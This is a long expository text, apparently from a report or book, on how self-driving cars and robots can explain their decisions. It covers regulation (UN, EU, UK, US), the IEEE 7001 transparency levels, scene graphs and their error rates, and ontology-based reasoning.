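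The design had not been built when they described it. They also acknowledge that any part that works separately from the central program would be difficult to explain. The self-driving car that stopped near cyclists had such a part in its emergency braking procedure.

The new UN rules for automated driving require a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, by the British transport research company TRL, compares it to an aircraft's black box. The recorder logs a time-stamped flag when, for example, the car falls back to a safe stop or the system brakes or signals. In spring 2026, the experts drafting the rules agreed to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

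At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would include the approach to most crossings. They would not cover an earlier decision, such as entering a narrow street too fast. Flags and images alone could show that Molly was in view and that the car braked one second before it hit her, but not whether the car failed to recognise her or recognised her and expected her to stop. Those faults need different repairs. An investigator who wants the internal data would have to get them from the manufacturer.

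Guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs calls for the data the recorder holds to be accessible through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. This would make investigators less dependent on the manufacturer's tools. Insurers would benefit too, because they need to know when the automated system was on. In Britain, for example, a 2018 law makes the insurer compensate the victims of a crash caused by an insured car that was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

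### Grades of transparency in IEEE 7001

In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues knew of no explainability standard for autonomous driving. The engineering body IEEE has since published IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard for all autonomous systems, from vehicles to medical software. It treats transparency as giving stakeholders honest information, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, in a form they can use, so an explanation would not count just because it is convincing.

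The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- bodies that certify safety
- incident and accident investigators
- expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings

For each group, it grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5. The first levels for users are documentation and then interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, she can also ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to her needs. For investigators, the levels concern what the system records.

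A system can score high for one group and low for another. For example, a care robot that talks about its actions but stores nothing would be fairly transparent to its user but useless to an investigator. The standard sets no minimum, but a buyer or regulator can use it to specify the levels a product must reach, and an assessor can use it to score an existing product.

The levels describe what kind of answer a system gives, so an assessor can easily verify that a robot responds to "why did you do that?". Verifying that the response gives the actual causes of the robot's action is much harder. A robot with a fluent text generator could appear to reach level 3 with explanations that have nothing to do with its decisions.

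### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets shared vehicle standards adopted two texts on automated driving with a common technical basis. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement that the EU and countries such as Japan and South Korea apply. It binds the parties that adopt it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a non-binding template that each country may choose to put into national law.

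Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object by late January 2027.

Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, including systems that may ask a driver to take over. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that the car stops in time for pedestrians at unlit crossings. It would then explain how the car detects pedestrians and how much distance it needs to stop, and provide evidence from simulation, a test track and public roads.

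The rules also require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product, and to monitor and report how their cars perform after sale (UN News, 2026). These reports cover "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

A safety case explains why a type of car is acceptably safe, not why a particular car braked. Going by these summaries, the rules require records and evidence of safety but give no one a right to an explanation of a single decision. Two proposals came closer to requiring one. In May 2026, the engineering association SAE proposed a clarification for collisions during a manufacturer's real-world tests or the tests that confirm its results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and provide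 an explanation. If the automated system had contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes before approval. Collisions after approval would go through the reporting process instead.

The other proposal, from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety organisation, covers cancelled handovers. When a user is supposed to take over driving but does not engage in time, the system may cancel the handover. The car would then have to promptly tell the user that it has done so and why. This would require the car to explain a decision as it happens, but only in that situation.

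The rules leave much to interpretation. Under proposed guidance, manufacturers would explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, with no single method preferred. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them. A successor group will consider amendments, including for end-to-end systems, and must deliver its drafts by January 2029.

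### European Union law

The EU has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, including shuttles in a defined area, vehicles on fixed routes and automated parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers to describe the system's functions, outline its software architecture and declare that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations.

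Manufacturers must also provide a "general explanation of the main design provisions" that keep the vehicle safe when something fails or conditions exceed its limits. An authority could learn from this that the car is designed to stop when its lidar fails, but not why a particular car stopped on a bridge. The regulation also requires manufacturers to collect and report data on safety in use.

The EU AI Act of 2024 seems at first to go further. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, four articles bear on explanation:

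- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let the organisation using the system interpret its output. Where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain that output.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it.
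- Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions that significantly affect them.

Article 86 is the only provision of the EU AI Act that entitles an affected person to an explanation of a single decision. The explanation covers the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article does not suit driving, because it applies only to decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a system listed in Annex III, for example in hiring or credit. A pedestrian could not use it to find out why a self-driving car failed to yield.

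The other three articles do not apply directly to cars either. Motor vehicles are in Section B of the Act's Annex I, a list of products with their own approval laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to these products, such as those that amend the approval laws. Under these amendments, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. Vehicle law could therefore come to require logs and human oversight.

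A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay makes little difference to cars. Machinery, including most industrial robots, was in Section A in 2024, so a robot with an AI safety component could have faced the high-risk duties in full. The negotiations over the amendment reopened the question of where to draw the boundary between the Act and machinery law, so the 2024 lists no longer reliably show which duties an industrial robot has to meet.

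The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires explanations more directly. If a machine's behaviour evolves and it works with some autonomy, the manufacturer must, where relevant, design it to communicate its planned actions to operators, "such as what it is going to do and why". The machine must also be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year to show an authority that the machine complies. A factory worker may therefore have a legal claim to be told why a robot is about to move, but the Act gives passengers in self-driving cars no equivalent.

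Omeiza and colleagues argue that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, should apply to self-driving cars because the cars can reveal where and when a passenger travels. The law requires organisations to provide meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions based on personal data. This requirement could matter if a taxi service automatically refused someone a ride because of her history. It is poorly suited to braking or steering, which are decisions about traffic rather than a person's data.

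### Britain and the United States

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, which aims for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act needs further regulations to take full effect, which the government has aimed to achieve in the second half of 2027.

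The Act does not require a car to explain its decisions. Instead, authorities can require companies to supply information, and a company can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. These inspectors will often have to reconstruct a single decision, so in practice a company may need to explain one even though the Act states no general duty to do so.

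The United States had no federal safety rule specific to automated driving in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin incorporating an adopted text, but they can decline if they give the UN forum their reasons in writing. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027. The proposed topics include safety cases, data recording and behaviour after a crash.

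### Explanations or measured performance

These laws mostly concern whether a car is safe and leave the reasons for its individual decisions to the manufacturer. Supporters of this approach reasonably point out that regulators do not license human drivers on how well they explain their braking, and that people are often wrong about their own reasons. A car that avoids collisions protects pedestrians whether or not anyone understands its neural network. If regulators required explanations, they might favour a system that gives readable reasons over a safer one that is harder to interpret, or reward companies for explanations that are plausible but not necessarily true.

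An explanation also covers only one of the many situations in which a car has to perform. A regulator who reads a faithful account of why a car stopped for one cyclist still doesn't know how often it fails to stop. Some useful measures of performance need no access to the car's software. The European Commission presented tests of simple safety indicators on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The data came from human drivers, so the scores may differ for automated cars, whose crashes may have other causes.

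Explanations are needed partly because serious accidents are so rare that it takes a great many miles to establish safety by counting them. If a car causes deaths at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a company needs this chance to be under 5%, so the car must drive at least about 3/r miles without causing a death. For one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers, that is 300 million miles. After each major software update, the earlier miles may no longer count as evidence.

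Companies can use near misses and simulations to get evidence sooner, but these predict deaths only if they share causes with real fatal accidents. Judging whether they do requires some knowledge of the causes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a robotic arm meant to capture space debris. Its developers wrote 20 requirements and tested the arm in simulation and on a physical testbed. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had appeared to be satisfied in simulation.

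A car can also perform well for the wrong reason. The car that stopped near every cyclist on the test track would have passed a test that counted only collisions, because its emergency braking made up for its planner's mistakes. A regulator that knew this would ask what happens when the emergency braking has less time to react, but the test results alone would give it no reason to.

For some robots, an inspector can ask such questions in advance. In the nuclear example, Luckcuck and colleagues imagine an inspector asking why the rover can't go to a waypoint too close to a waste drum. The central program tries out the instruction without moving the rover, finds that no plan permits it, and reports the rule that forbids it. This tests a refusal that the inspector might otherwise never see. But each question tests only one instruction, and the answer relies on the rover's map. If the map puts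 the drum in the wrong place, the rover can still get too close even though the explanation accurately describes the program's reasoning. For programs of this kind, developers can instead use software that checks every decision the program could make against a safety rule, which is stronger evidence than any number of answers to individual questions. Nobody can currently do this for a large learned driving model.

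Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum in March 2026 that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). In October, the Netherlands proposed managing AI in vehicles mainly through organisational processes, which would avoid product-specific AI tests and new approvals for model updates. An audit of such processes can show that a company works carefully, but it doesn't measure how the car drives or explain why it drives that way.

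Regulators seem to need evidence about causes more often than explanations in words. A fluent explanation from the car would add little, either when they approve a fleet or when they investigate a serious failure. Approval should rest mainly on performance, because the decision concerns the whole fleet. But if a manufacturer claims in its safety case that a car slows because it has detected a pedestrian, it should have to test that claim, for instance by removing the pedestrian from the recorded data and checking that the car no longer slows. After a serious failure, the regulator needs to know what caused a single decision, because it must judge whether other cars will do the same thing.

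### Matching the explanation to the audience

The table covers people who use or meet a robot and people who judge it later. The times are rough estimates based on what each task allows.

| Audience | Question | Evidence needed | Level of detail | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Why did it do that? | The object or event that changed the car's behaviour | One sentence, with more on request | Seconds to minutes |
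| Driver taking over | What is it doing, and what must I do? | The current action and the hazard | A few words | Seconds |
| Pedestrian | Will it wait for me? | The car's next move | A signal or the car's motion | A second or two |
| Remote operator | Should it continue or park? | Position error, state of the sensors, live images | An alarm, then figures | Seconds to minutes |
| Developer | Which component failed, and will it happen again? | Data passed between components, and replays with changed inputs | Full technical detail | Days to weeks |
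| Technician | Which part needs repair? | Fault records and tests of sensors, brakes and steering | One part at a time | Minutes to hours |
| Accident investigator | What caused the crash? | Sensor data, internal results, software version and physical evidence | A full timeline, with tests of possible causes | Weeks to months |
| Insurer | Who or what was driving, and who pays? | The record of control and the investigator's findings | A short account with times | Weeks to months |
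| Auditor or approval authority | Is this type of vehicle safe enough? | The safety case, test results and tests of its causal claims | The whole system, with selected decisions in depth | Months |
| Regulator | Should the fleet stop, or the rules change? | Accident rates and causes that recur across vehicles | Totals, with detail on serious cases | Days for a suspension, years for new rules |

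## How a scene graph records what the robot perceived

A one-sentence answer for a passenger and a timeline for an investigator both require a record of what the robot had perceived when it made its decision. A scene graph stores facts, such as that a cyclist was approaching, in a form a program can search. Video alone is a poor record because a program cannot look up "cyclist" or "approaching" in pixels.

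The graph at time t is a pair G_t = (V_t, E_t). V_t is the set of nodes, one per object, each with an identity, a category such as "cyclist", a location, and attributes such as speed. E_t is the set of edges, each a triple (subject, relation, object). The order matters because (cup, on, table) and (table, on, cup) describe different scenes. *PSGAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller version for photographs, in which a node has only a category and a mask marking the object's pixels. A robot's graph also needs the time stamp, because a graph from one second after a car braked may include a pedestrian who was not the reason it braked, since the car had not yet detected her.

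### A car, a cyclist and a parked van

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) towards a crossing 28 m ahead. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s is 15 m from the same point, on a path that crosses the car's lane. The road is wet, and a parked van stands near the crossing. The car brakes. A graph of the moment before could contain these triples, with attributes written in the same form as relations:

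| Triple | Possible source |
|---|---|
| (car, has speed, 12 m/s) | Wheel sensors |
| (car, approaches, crossing), distance 28 m | The car's position on a map |
| (cyclist, has speed, 5 m/s) | Tracking over several frames |
| (cyclist, approaches, crossing), distance 15 m | Geometric rule |
| (cyclist, has path intersecting, car) | Geometric rule and map |
| (road, has surface, wet) | Learned model, from images or tyre noise |
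| (van, has state, parked) | Tracking |
| (van, is near, crossing) | Geometric rule |

At constant speed, the car would reach the crossing in 28 / 12 ≈ 2.3 seconds and the cyclist in 15 / 5 = 3.0 seconds. They would narrowly miss each other. A car 4.5 m long would clear the crossing after about 2.7 seconds, when the cyclist's front wheel would still be about 1.5 m away.

The graph lists the cyclist, the wet road and the van, but it does not mark any of them as the reason for braking. The van may be irrelevant, or it may have hidden the cyclist until just before the robot braked.

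Storing the source of each triple also helps. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) describes 300 driving graphs in which every edge records whether it came from a map annotation, a geometric rule or a model's prediction. An investigator can then check a map edge against the map and treat a predicted edge with more suspicion. These graphs average about 42 nodes and 51 edges per camera image, so even one image contains far more facts than an explanation can cite.

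### Detecting and tracking objects

To build a graph, a detector first draws a box or mask around each object and assigns it a category. Liu and colleagues report that models processing the whole image at one fixed resolution are biased towards large, central objects and often miss relations involving objects that are small or near the edge. They treat a relation as prone to this error if the two objects' boxes together cover less than 20% of the image or lie near its border. The cyclist could easily be such a case because she is still 15 m from the point the car is heading for.

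A tracker then matches detections from one frame to the next, so the cyclist keeps the same identity and the car can calculate her speed from her change in position. In *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026), each object has a permanent node linked to a separate state for every frame. A program can use such a graph to look up when the cyclist first appeared or when the van stopped moving.

Some of these states may be guesses, because the same system records vehicles as stopped and pedestrians as standing when the data contain no motion attribute. An explanation such as "the pedestrian was standing still" could then rest on a default rather than an observation, so defaults need a source label too.

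A missing edge can also mean several things. *A Semantic Knowledge Graph Construction Pipeline for Vehicle Intention Prediction in nuScenes* (2026) reports on 18,538 records of road users. Of these, 911 have no relation for movement towards the car because the road user had only just appeared and the program had no earlier frame to compare. Another 3,372 have no spatial relation because they were more than 50 m away. About 10,400 have no collision-risk level because they were stationary or moving away. An explainer who finds no risk edge for the cyclist should check which of these rules applied before concluding that the car had judged her safe.

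### Relations from rules

Many driving systems calculate relations from positions and a map. Zipfl and Zöllner (2021), in *Towards Traffic Scene Description*, first match each road user to one or more lanes. For a vehicle at distance d from a lane's centre line and at an angle φ to it, the match has the score

P = exp(−d² / 2σ_d²) · exp(−(cos φ − 1)² / 2σ_φ²)

The two σ values set how quickly the score falls as the vehicle moves off the centre line or turns away from the lane's direction. A vehicle exactly on the centre line and aligned with the lane scores 1. At a junction, a turning car may match several lanes, and the program keeps all of them.

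It then compares the lanes ahead of each pair of road users. The pair gets a "longitudinal" edge if one follows the other, a "lateral" edge if they are in neighbouring lanes, and an "intersecting" edge if their lanes cross or merge further on. An intersecting edge also stores the distance to the crossing point, so the edges between the car and the cyclist would hold the 28 m and the 15 m.

The method depends heavily on the map. Zipfl and Zöllner score bicycles the same way as cars, so a cyclist crossing where the map shows no cycle path would match the car's lane poorly, because she is riding at right angles to it. They avoid losing pedestrians this way by matching them to nearby lanes whatever direction the pedestrians face. The program also discards distant objects such as vehicles in car parks, and the graph cannot represent blind spots, so it could not show whether the van had hidden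 the cyclist.

In a large set of recorded traffic, the graph contained every road user in more than 99.9% of scenes. In one exception, a vehicle was too far from any lane to be matched to one, probably because of a tracking error. But Zipfl and Zöllner acknowledge that the method describes only scenes that follow the traffic rules. A car that mounts the pavement to avoid an obstacle may disappear from the graph, and an investigator is especially likely to ask about such a scene.

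Building a scene graph from camera images introduces further errors. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) examined RS2V, an open-source program that builds driving graphs this way. RS2V estimates positions by projecting the image onto a flat view from above, using a fixed calibration. When an uneven road tips the car up or down, the positions become unreliable, as do the lanes and relations that depend on them. Hard braking also tips a car forward, so the positions recorded just after braking starts may be among the worst. RS2V also computes spatial relations as if all objects faced the same way, so it would misidentify what is in front of a cyclist crossing from the side.

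### Relations from learned models

A simple distance rule can't define relations such as "waiting for" or "holding", so a learned model typically selects the relation using the image features of the two objects and of the area containing both. These models also learn which relations are common. According to *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation* (2026), they favour frequent ones such as "on", which makes graphs of traffic less useful. For example, "cyclist on road" can be true without helping to explain why a car braked.

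A model may even output a relation that the image doesn't support. *CAGE-SGG* (Guang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs "cup on table" because cups are usually on tables, although a person is holding this one. The paper's system removes the evidence for a relation, for instance by masking the table, and checks whether the model's confidence drops. This tests whether the edge depends on the image, but not whether the robot's action depends on the edge.

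*EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber, S N and colleagues, 2026) generated graphs of a robot arm's workspace from a simulator, where the true positions are known, then tested whether vision-language models could produce the same triples from camera images. The models often gave plausible relations but struggled with depth and with relations that change with the viewpoint. A bowl may look large because it is big or because it is close to the camera, and one image isn't always enough to tell which.

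### Roads, rooms and layers

The graph that Gadd and colleagues planned to extend describes only the road. In *Reading between the Lanes* (2018), Kunze, Bruls and colleagues used neural networks to mark kerbs and painted lines in camera images. A parser then assembled these into a hierarchy in which a scene has a road, a road has kerbs and lanes, and a lane has markings. The parser worked much as a language parser groups words into phrases, using a grammar with probabilities learned from annotated scenes.

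They presented a few examples, selected by hand because the grammar allowed many readings of each scene, and did not measure accuracy. In one example, the networks missed a stop line and a bicycle symbol. In another, a cycle lane overlapped a zigzag line, which the grammar could not represent because it assumed that lanes lie side by side. The hierarchy could still be used to apply written road rules to the graph, for instance to recognise a cycle lane by its width.

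Indoor robots use similar hierarchies in three dimensions, with layers for buildings, rooms, places and the objects in them. A household robot can then record that a mug is on a table and the table is in the kitchen, and answer "in the kitchen" or "on the table" depending on who asks. *Collaborative Dynamic 3D Scene Graphs for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the idea to cities, with intersections in place of rooms and roads in place of corridors. *GraphPilot* (2025) adds edges for traffic regulation, such as a "controls traffic of" edge from a traffic light to a lane. Without such an edge, a graph might record a red light and a stopped car but not whether the light applied to that car.

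### How errors add up

Suppose an explanation of the braking includes the statement "A cyclist was approaching the crossing, and a parked van stood near it." It cites three objects (cyclist, crossing and van) and two relations (approaching and near). If the system identifies objects correctly 95% of the time and relations 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole statement is right is

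0.95³ × 0.80² ≈ 0.55

So almost half of such statements would contain at least one error, although each part is usually right. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since rain on the lens can cause several at once. The share of statements with no errors would be 80% if errors clustered in the same scenes as much as possible, and 45% if they never coincided.

The 80% is an assumption, and published results are hard to compare with it. The usual measure, recall at 50, is the share of an image's human-annotated relations that appear among the model's 50 highest-ranked predictions. Guang and colleagues list results for VG150, a standard set of photographs with 150 object categories and 50 relations. When given the true objects, the strongest earlier method had a recall of 70.5%. When it also had to find the objects, recall was 33.1%. When recall was averaged over relation types, so that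 rare relations counted as much as common ones, the figures were 24.0% and 13.2%. Their own method raised the 13.2% to 15.3%.

These numbers are low partly because of the test. According to *REACT++* (2026), VG150 has severe biases and ambiguous categories such as "people" and "men". Recall also doesn't show how many of the 50 predictions were false, which matters most to someone using one in an explanation. Driving systems that calculate relations from lidar and a map may do much better, but these photographs don't test them.

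*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) reports precision, the share of stated relations that are true. Its method estimates which relations from the vision-language model BLIP-2 are reliable and discards the rest. When it kept 61.9% of 312 relations, 69.5% of those were correct. A stricter setting raised precision to 84.3% but kept only 38 relations, or 12.2%. With these values in place of 80%, the statement about the cyclist would be entirely correct about 41% of the time at the looser setting and 61% at the stricter one. The stricter graph would also be much more likely to omit the relation that mattered.

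A scene graph can contain a wrong number even when every label is right. If the car underestimates the cyclist's distance by 3 m, it calculates that she will reach the crossing in 2.4 seconds, almost exactly when the car does, instead of 3.0. The edge is still correctly labelled "intersecting", but the car now predicts a collision rather than a near miss. An explanation of why it braked hard would have to include the wrong estimate, because the car might have braked more gently if it had used the true distance.

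### Explaining a robot's failures from a graph

*Semantic-Based Explainable AI* (Das and Chernova, 2021) used scene graphs to explain to untrained people why a household robot could not pick something up. For example, the explanation might be that a credit card is underneath a newspaper. Earlier explanations, written for a fixed set of situations, would describe the card only as "occluded".

They trained a model on simulated images of cluttered rooms, each with about 13 objects and 30 spatial relations. Given the true bounding boxes and object names, the model chose the right relation 84.9% of the time, so this figure excludes detection errors. Most of its mistakes were between similar labels, such as "close to" and "near", but it also confused "in" with "on", which matters because a person would reach differently for something in a box than for something on it.

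A simple explanation listed every relation involving the object, which tended to obscure the cause. Das and Chernova therefore added pairwise ranking, using classifiers to compare two relations at a time and predict which better described the failure, or whether both did equally. The explanation then cited only the top-ranked relation or relations.

In the main study, 90 people looked at 16 failures without explanations and then at 16 others with the explanation for their group. They had to select the causes and the actions that would fix the problem. The six groups, of 15 people each, got:

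- no explanation
- an explanation from the earlier method
- all relations, from a correct graph
- ranked relations, from a correct graph
- all relations, from the model's graph
- ranked relations, from the model's graph

Across all failures, people given ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than people in the other four groups, whether the explanations came from the correct graph or the model's graph. Results for choosing a remedy were broadly similar. For failures with several spatial causes, only ranked explanations from the correct graph produced a significant improvement. This may be partly because the model's errors compound. If it gets each relation right 84.9% of the time, it gets two right about 72% of the time.

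The researchers labelled the cause of each failure in the ranking's training examples from their own knowledge of the scenario, so the classifiers learned to select what an informed observer would blame. When a card is under a newspaper, the newspaper is probably the correct cause. But if the robot had failed because its gripper was miscalibrated, the graph would still contain the newspaper and the system would still cite it.

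### A robot that acts through its graph

*SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) makes the graph part of how a robot arm in a simulated kitchen decides what to do. Each object becomes a node, described by a cropped image and the coordinates of its bounding box, and every node connects to every other. A learned module scores the nodes for the current instruction, such as closing a drawer, keeps the highest-scoring ones and sets the weight of the rest to zero. A network condenses the remaining nodes into one numerical code. The part that generates the arm's movements receives this code and the instruction but no other information about the scene, so the pruned graph also serves as the explanation.

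Across 24 tasks, the policy that used the pruned graph succeeded in 19.5% of attempts, compared with 17.0% with the full graph and 14.8% with the camera image alone. When unfamiliar objects were added to the kitchen, the success rate fell to 11.5% with the image but barely changed with the pruned graph, at 19.2%. All three policies were weak, and the one that used the pruned graph almost never picked up an object and placed it elsewhere.

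These results also relied on true object outlines from the simulator. When a detector supplied the outlines, success with one version of the full graph fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, below the image policy. The researchers had not trained the policy on detected objects, and they did not report this test for the pruned graph. The evidence does not yet show that acting through a graph improves performance on a real robot.

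The explanations were most informative when they looked wrong. For the task of closing a single door, the pruned graph contained little besides the robot's base and gripper. It left out the cabinet and the microwave, although training had encouraged the model to select relevant objects. The arm still succeeded in 65.5% of attempts. Mattes and colleagues infer that the doors in the training data were in such predictable places that the robot had learned a fixed movement. Using a language model to choose the relevant objects would have hidden this problem, because it would have included the door every time.

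The door's omission from the graph does not quite prove that it had no influence. The scoring module processes all the objects before it discards any, so a discarded object could still affect which nodes stay and how much weight they get. A cropped image of the gripper may also show part of the door next to it. Moving the door and checking whether the arm follows would settle the question.

An object's inclusion in the graph is even weaker evidence, because in some tasks two copies of the model trained from different random starting points selected different objects, apart from the robot's own parts. The graph's edges record only distances, not named relations, so it could support a statement such as "the drawer was among the objects used" but not "because the drawer was open".

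### In the decision path or beside it

Other systems fall between these two. *GraphPilot* gives a language-based driving model a text version of the graph as an additional input. Jaber and colleagues did the same for robot arms, which then succeeded more often on some tasks and less often on others, so the added text can at least change what a robot does. *Relationally Grounded Latent World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the graph only during training, to teach the model to make its internal code for an image resemble a code for the graph of the same scene. The table shows how each arrangement applies to the braking car.

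| Role of the graph | What an explainer can claim about the cyclist without further tests |
|---|---|
| The car acts only through the graph | If she is in the graph, she may have affected the braking. If she is missing, the planner had no direct information about her. |
| The graph is one input among several | If she is in the graph, she may have affected the braking. If she is missing, she may still have done so through the camera image. |
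| The graph was used only in training | The model practised representing cyclists and their positions. Whether it did so here is unknown. |
| A separate program builds the graph to explain the car | She was there, if the graph is accurate. Whether the planner detected her is unknown. |

A scene graph that the robot used to make a decision can help explain that decision even when the graph is wrong. If a car braked because it had recorded a plastic bag as a cyclist, a developer needs to see the mistaken label to find the fault. Correcting the label afterwards would make the graph describe the street more accurately, but the graph would no longer show why the car braked.

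When a scene graph comes from a separate detector, its accuracy can make a false explanation more convincing. The planner in the test-track car missed cyclists, but a good separate detector would have recorded each one correctly. A program that turned the detector's graph into sentences would then have repeated the safety driver's mistake and included accurate distances.

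## What an ontology adds to a scene graph

The braking car's scene graph records that a cyclist was approaching a crossing, but not that the car might have to let her pass. To a program that reads the graph, "cyclist" is only a label, with no more meaning than "object 17". An ontology connects these labels to general statements, such as "every cyclist is a vulnerable road user", from which the program can derive facts that no sensor recorded.

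### Classes, axioms and a worked inference

Classes are kinds of things, such as Cyclist. Relations, such as "approaches", hold between things. Individuals are the particular things in a scene, here cyclist-1, car-1 and crossing-1. Axioms are statements in a formal logic that restrict what the other terms can mean. For example, an axiom can state that if one thing is on another, the second is not on the first, so a program can reject a graph in which the cup is on the table and the table is on the cup.

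The scene graph supplies facts about individuals, and the ontology supplies general statements. A reasoner is a program that combines the two. Suppose the cyclist has reached the crossing and the ontology contains these statements:

- Cyclist ⊑ VulnerableRoadUser (every cyclist is a vulnerable road user)
- Car ⊑ Vehicle (every car is a vehicle)
- VulnerableRoadUser(x) ∧ Crossing(c) ∧ on(x, c) → hasPriorityAt(x, c)
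- Vehicle(v) ∧ approaches(v, c) ∧ hasPriorityAt(x, c) → mustYieldTo(v, x)

The reasoner then takes three steps:

1. Cyclist-1 is a cyclist, so she is a vulnerable road user.
2. She is on crossing-1, so she has priority there.
3. Car-1 is a vehicle approaching crossing-1, so it must yield to her.

The rules are simplified, since countries differ on whether someone riding across a crossing has priority.

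Writing out the steps can expose a false explanation. When the car braked, the cyclist was still approaching the crossing, 15 m from the point where their paths cross, so the second and third steps do not follow. It would therefore be false to tell a passenger that the car braked "because a cyclist on the crossing had priority".

Ontology languages usually treat an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false. If the priority rule applied only at crossings without traffic lights, a graph that contains no traffic light would therefore not be enough to apply it. Someone would have to record that the crossing has no lights. This suits an investigator, because a missing edge can mean many things, but it is awkward for a moving car that has to act on incomplete information. Confalonieri and Guizzardi note in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* that richer logical languages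 express more, but that reasoning in them can be incomplete or impractically slow.

### Levels of abstraction and shared terms

The class axioms arrange the classes in a hierarchy. Cyclist-1, a particular rider on a bicycle, is a cyclist, a vulnerable road user and a road user. A program can replace a term with a more general one and the statement stays true. For example, if a cyclist is approaching, a road user is approaching. From the same record, a developer's log can therefore refer to cyclist-1, a passenger can hear "a cyclist", and a regulator can count incidents involving vulnerable road users.

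The hierarchy also helps when perception is uncertain. Suppose a detector gives a 55% chance that an object is a cyclist, 40% that it is someone on an e-scooter and 5% that it is a litter bin. If the ontology classes both kinds of rider as vulnerable road users, there is a 95% chance that the object is one, and an explanation can use that more general term.

Abstraction depends on accurate definitions. Confalonieri and Guizzardi illustrate abstraction with a program that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping" peak segment, while a lay reader reads that the patient has high blood pressure, because the example ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings. That definition is wrong, since blood pressure is a separate measurement, but a reasoner would still apply it and give the lay reader a simple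 but incorrect explanation.

The hierarchy also doesn't determine which level is right for an explanation. If the planner brakes for anything solid in its path, "because of a cyclist" is too specific, since it would also have braked for a litter bin. "Because of a road user" is too general if the planner leaves extra room only for cyclists.

An ontology also gives different programs and readers the same definition of each term. A perception module may output "bicycle" both for a bicycle with a rider and for one chained to a railing. Only the rider can have priority, so if the ontology separates Bicycle from Cyclist, the developers must settle which one the module has detected.

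### Standards and ontologies for robots

Olivares-Alarcos, Andriella and colleagues, in *Robot explanatory narratives of collaborative and adaptive experiences*, name two IEEE standards intended as common references for the field. IEEE 1872-2015 covers robotics and automation in general, and IEEE 1872.2-2021 covers autonomous robots. Both help with explanation indirectly, by giving different manufacturers' records a common vocabulary. Unlike the transparency standard IEEE 7001, they do not grade a robot on the information it can give people.

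KnowRob is a software framework that loads ontologies, stores a robot's experiences and answers queries about them. Each stored episode links raw data, such as images, forces and positions, to a symbolic log of tasks, goals and observed effects. KnowRob resembles the recorder that Winfield and Jirotka proposed, but a program can search it by meaning. It helps explain decisions by time-stamping each fact, so a query can recover what the robot had recorded at a given moment.

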